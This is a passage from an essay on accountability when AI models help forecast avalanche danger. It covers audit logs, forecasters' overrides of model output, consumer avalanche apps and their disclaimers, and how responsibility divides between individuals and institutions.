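The log must record the version of every model in the chain, including the weather model. Techel and colleagues report that the Swiss models switched to a different national weather model in the winter of 2024/25, so an investigator who knew only the version of the danger-level model could rerun it with the wrong weather data. A rerun must also leave out measurements made after the original run, which the expert evidence in the Evolène case included. The log must also distinguish a missing forecast from a forecast of low danger.

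Asking forecasters to explain only their decisions to override the model could give tired forecasters another reason to agree with it, since disagreeing would take five minutes of writing and agreeing would take one click. Green notes that agencies already use written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and says researchers should evaluate these measures. When the software flags a problem, asking for a short reason for either agreeing or disagreeing would remove most of the imbalance without making forecasters explain every routine assessment.

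The warning service shouldn't be the only one to hold the records, since it may be under investigation itself. An outside auditor could keep a copy and regularly check that it is complete. If the software saves the danger level but not what the screen showed, the auditor should discover this before a fatal accident.

### When the skier is the last reviewer

A model's forecast can also go straight to the people who use it. Techel and colleagues write that services could already offer such forecasts with little loss of predictive performance, at least in Switzerland. But the models don't assess individual slopes. The platform Skitourenguru tries to assess particular places by combining the regional avalanche forecast with rules about terrain.

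Andrew Brady, an engineer at the US mountain weather company OpenSnow, said in March 2026 that the company is working on a model that could predict avalanche danger up to 15 days ahead, according to KPCW's *Forecasters employ new AI tool to predict hazardous weather*. By comparison, SLF's snowpack forecasts cover 27 hours. KPCW gives no figures on the model's accuracy. A forecast for the weekend after next might help someone choose between two destinations, but relying on it without checking again on the morning of the tour would be dangerous.

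Skiers meet some of the tests much better than drivers do. They can choose another slope, they usually have an evening to plan, and their own group releases most of the slab avalanches that bury them. It is therefore reasonable to hold skiers responsible for their choice of route, but only within limits, because they can also release an avalanche onto strangers below who never saw the app.

Skiers are worst placed to judge the forecast itself. Hartmann and Smith use the term "digital expert halo" for the unearned authority that information gains by appearing on a screen. Before a 2025 accident at Radio Tower Peak, a group used mapping apps to choose what looked like a gentle traverse below steeper ground. Investigators pointed out that commonly used elevation models, with ten-metre cells, can leave out a small cliff, so the skiers could read the map correctly and still not know that something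 was missing.

Hartmann and Smith warn that apps which reduce complex conditions to red or green may discourage critical thinking, and that people can mistake a green danger rating for permission to go. They also list powder alerts, which OpenSnow sends, as a possible source of urgency. If one app announced fresh snow and also rated the avalanche danger, its designers would have to make sure that the snow alert didn't distract users from the danger rating.

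The same technology can correct misplaced confidence. An avalanche educator added slope-angle shading to a map of a popular tour that people regarded as safe, and found that the usual route ran beneath several avalanche paths. This is a reason to improve such tools rather than withhold them. In an earlier study that Hartmann and Smith cite, researchers interviewed the creators of six avalanche apps and found that they had done little to evaluate the apps.

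A provider can't meet its responsibility with a disclaimer alone. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Tesla's steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, while insisting that drivers remained responsible. An avalanche app would do something similar if it rated slopes in colours that suggested certainty but told users in small print not to rely on the ratings. The provider should show the forecast's age, resolution and missing data next to the rating, and test whether ordinary users understand this information. A user who then ignores a clear warning is much more responsible than one who never had a fair chance to notice it.

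### Personal or institutional responsibility?

The best argument for personal responsibility is that an institution acts only through people. Söffker and Shyshova review the usual reasons for leaving the final decision to a person, one of which is that only people can weigh moral considerations and answer for the result. If a service pays compensation after a forecaster knowingly ignores an alarm, the money doesn't address what the forecaster did. Shared responsibility can also weaken everyone's sense of duty, as may happen when a disaster plan assigns a task to one office "or" another.

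Being answerable doesn't make a person more accurate, however. Söffker and Shyshova report an experiment in which people identified objects in traffic images within seconds. When the AI marked objects first and a person checked them, about 20% of the results were wrong. When people judged first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider, about 30% were wrong. People working alone were wrong 15% of the time when they had six or eight seconds, but 38% of the time when they had ten. The AI alone was wrong about 11% of the time, on a measure that isn't directly comparable. The experiment suggests that having people judge first doesn't always help, though recognising objects in seconds is very different from preparing a bulletin over an afternoon.

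The most persuasive argument for institutional responsibility is that many misses will happen whoever is on duty. If every forecaster at the service catches 60% of the three serious model errors in the invented winter described earlier, an average of 1.2 errors a winter will reach the public. Dismissing the forecaster who was on duty and hiring another with the same ability would not change that average. The service could lower it by giving reviewers fewer regions, comparing the snowfall figures automatically or choosing a better model.

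Institutional responsibility can also become an excuse. Taxpayers may pay the compensation while the managers who approved a bad system move on to other jobs. The service should therefore name the person who approves the system and its oversight each autumn, and give that person the authority to delay its use. A named person is then answerable for the decision that most affects how many errors get through.

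Under this arrangement, the duty forecaster is responsible for what she saw, understood and had time to change. The local authority is responsible for the road, and the developer for faults and for limits it failed to disclose. The forecaster also needs a way to object before an accident. If she reports in November that 90 seconds per region is too short for a meaningful check, the manager must change the workload, stop calling the procedure a review, or accept responsibility in writing for leaving the workload unchanged.
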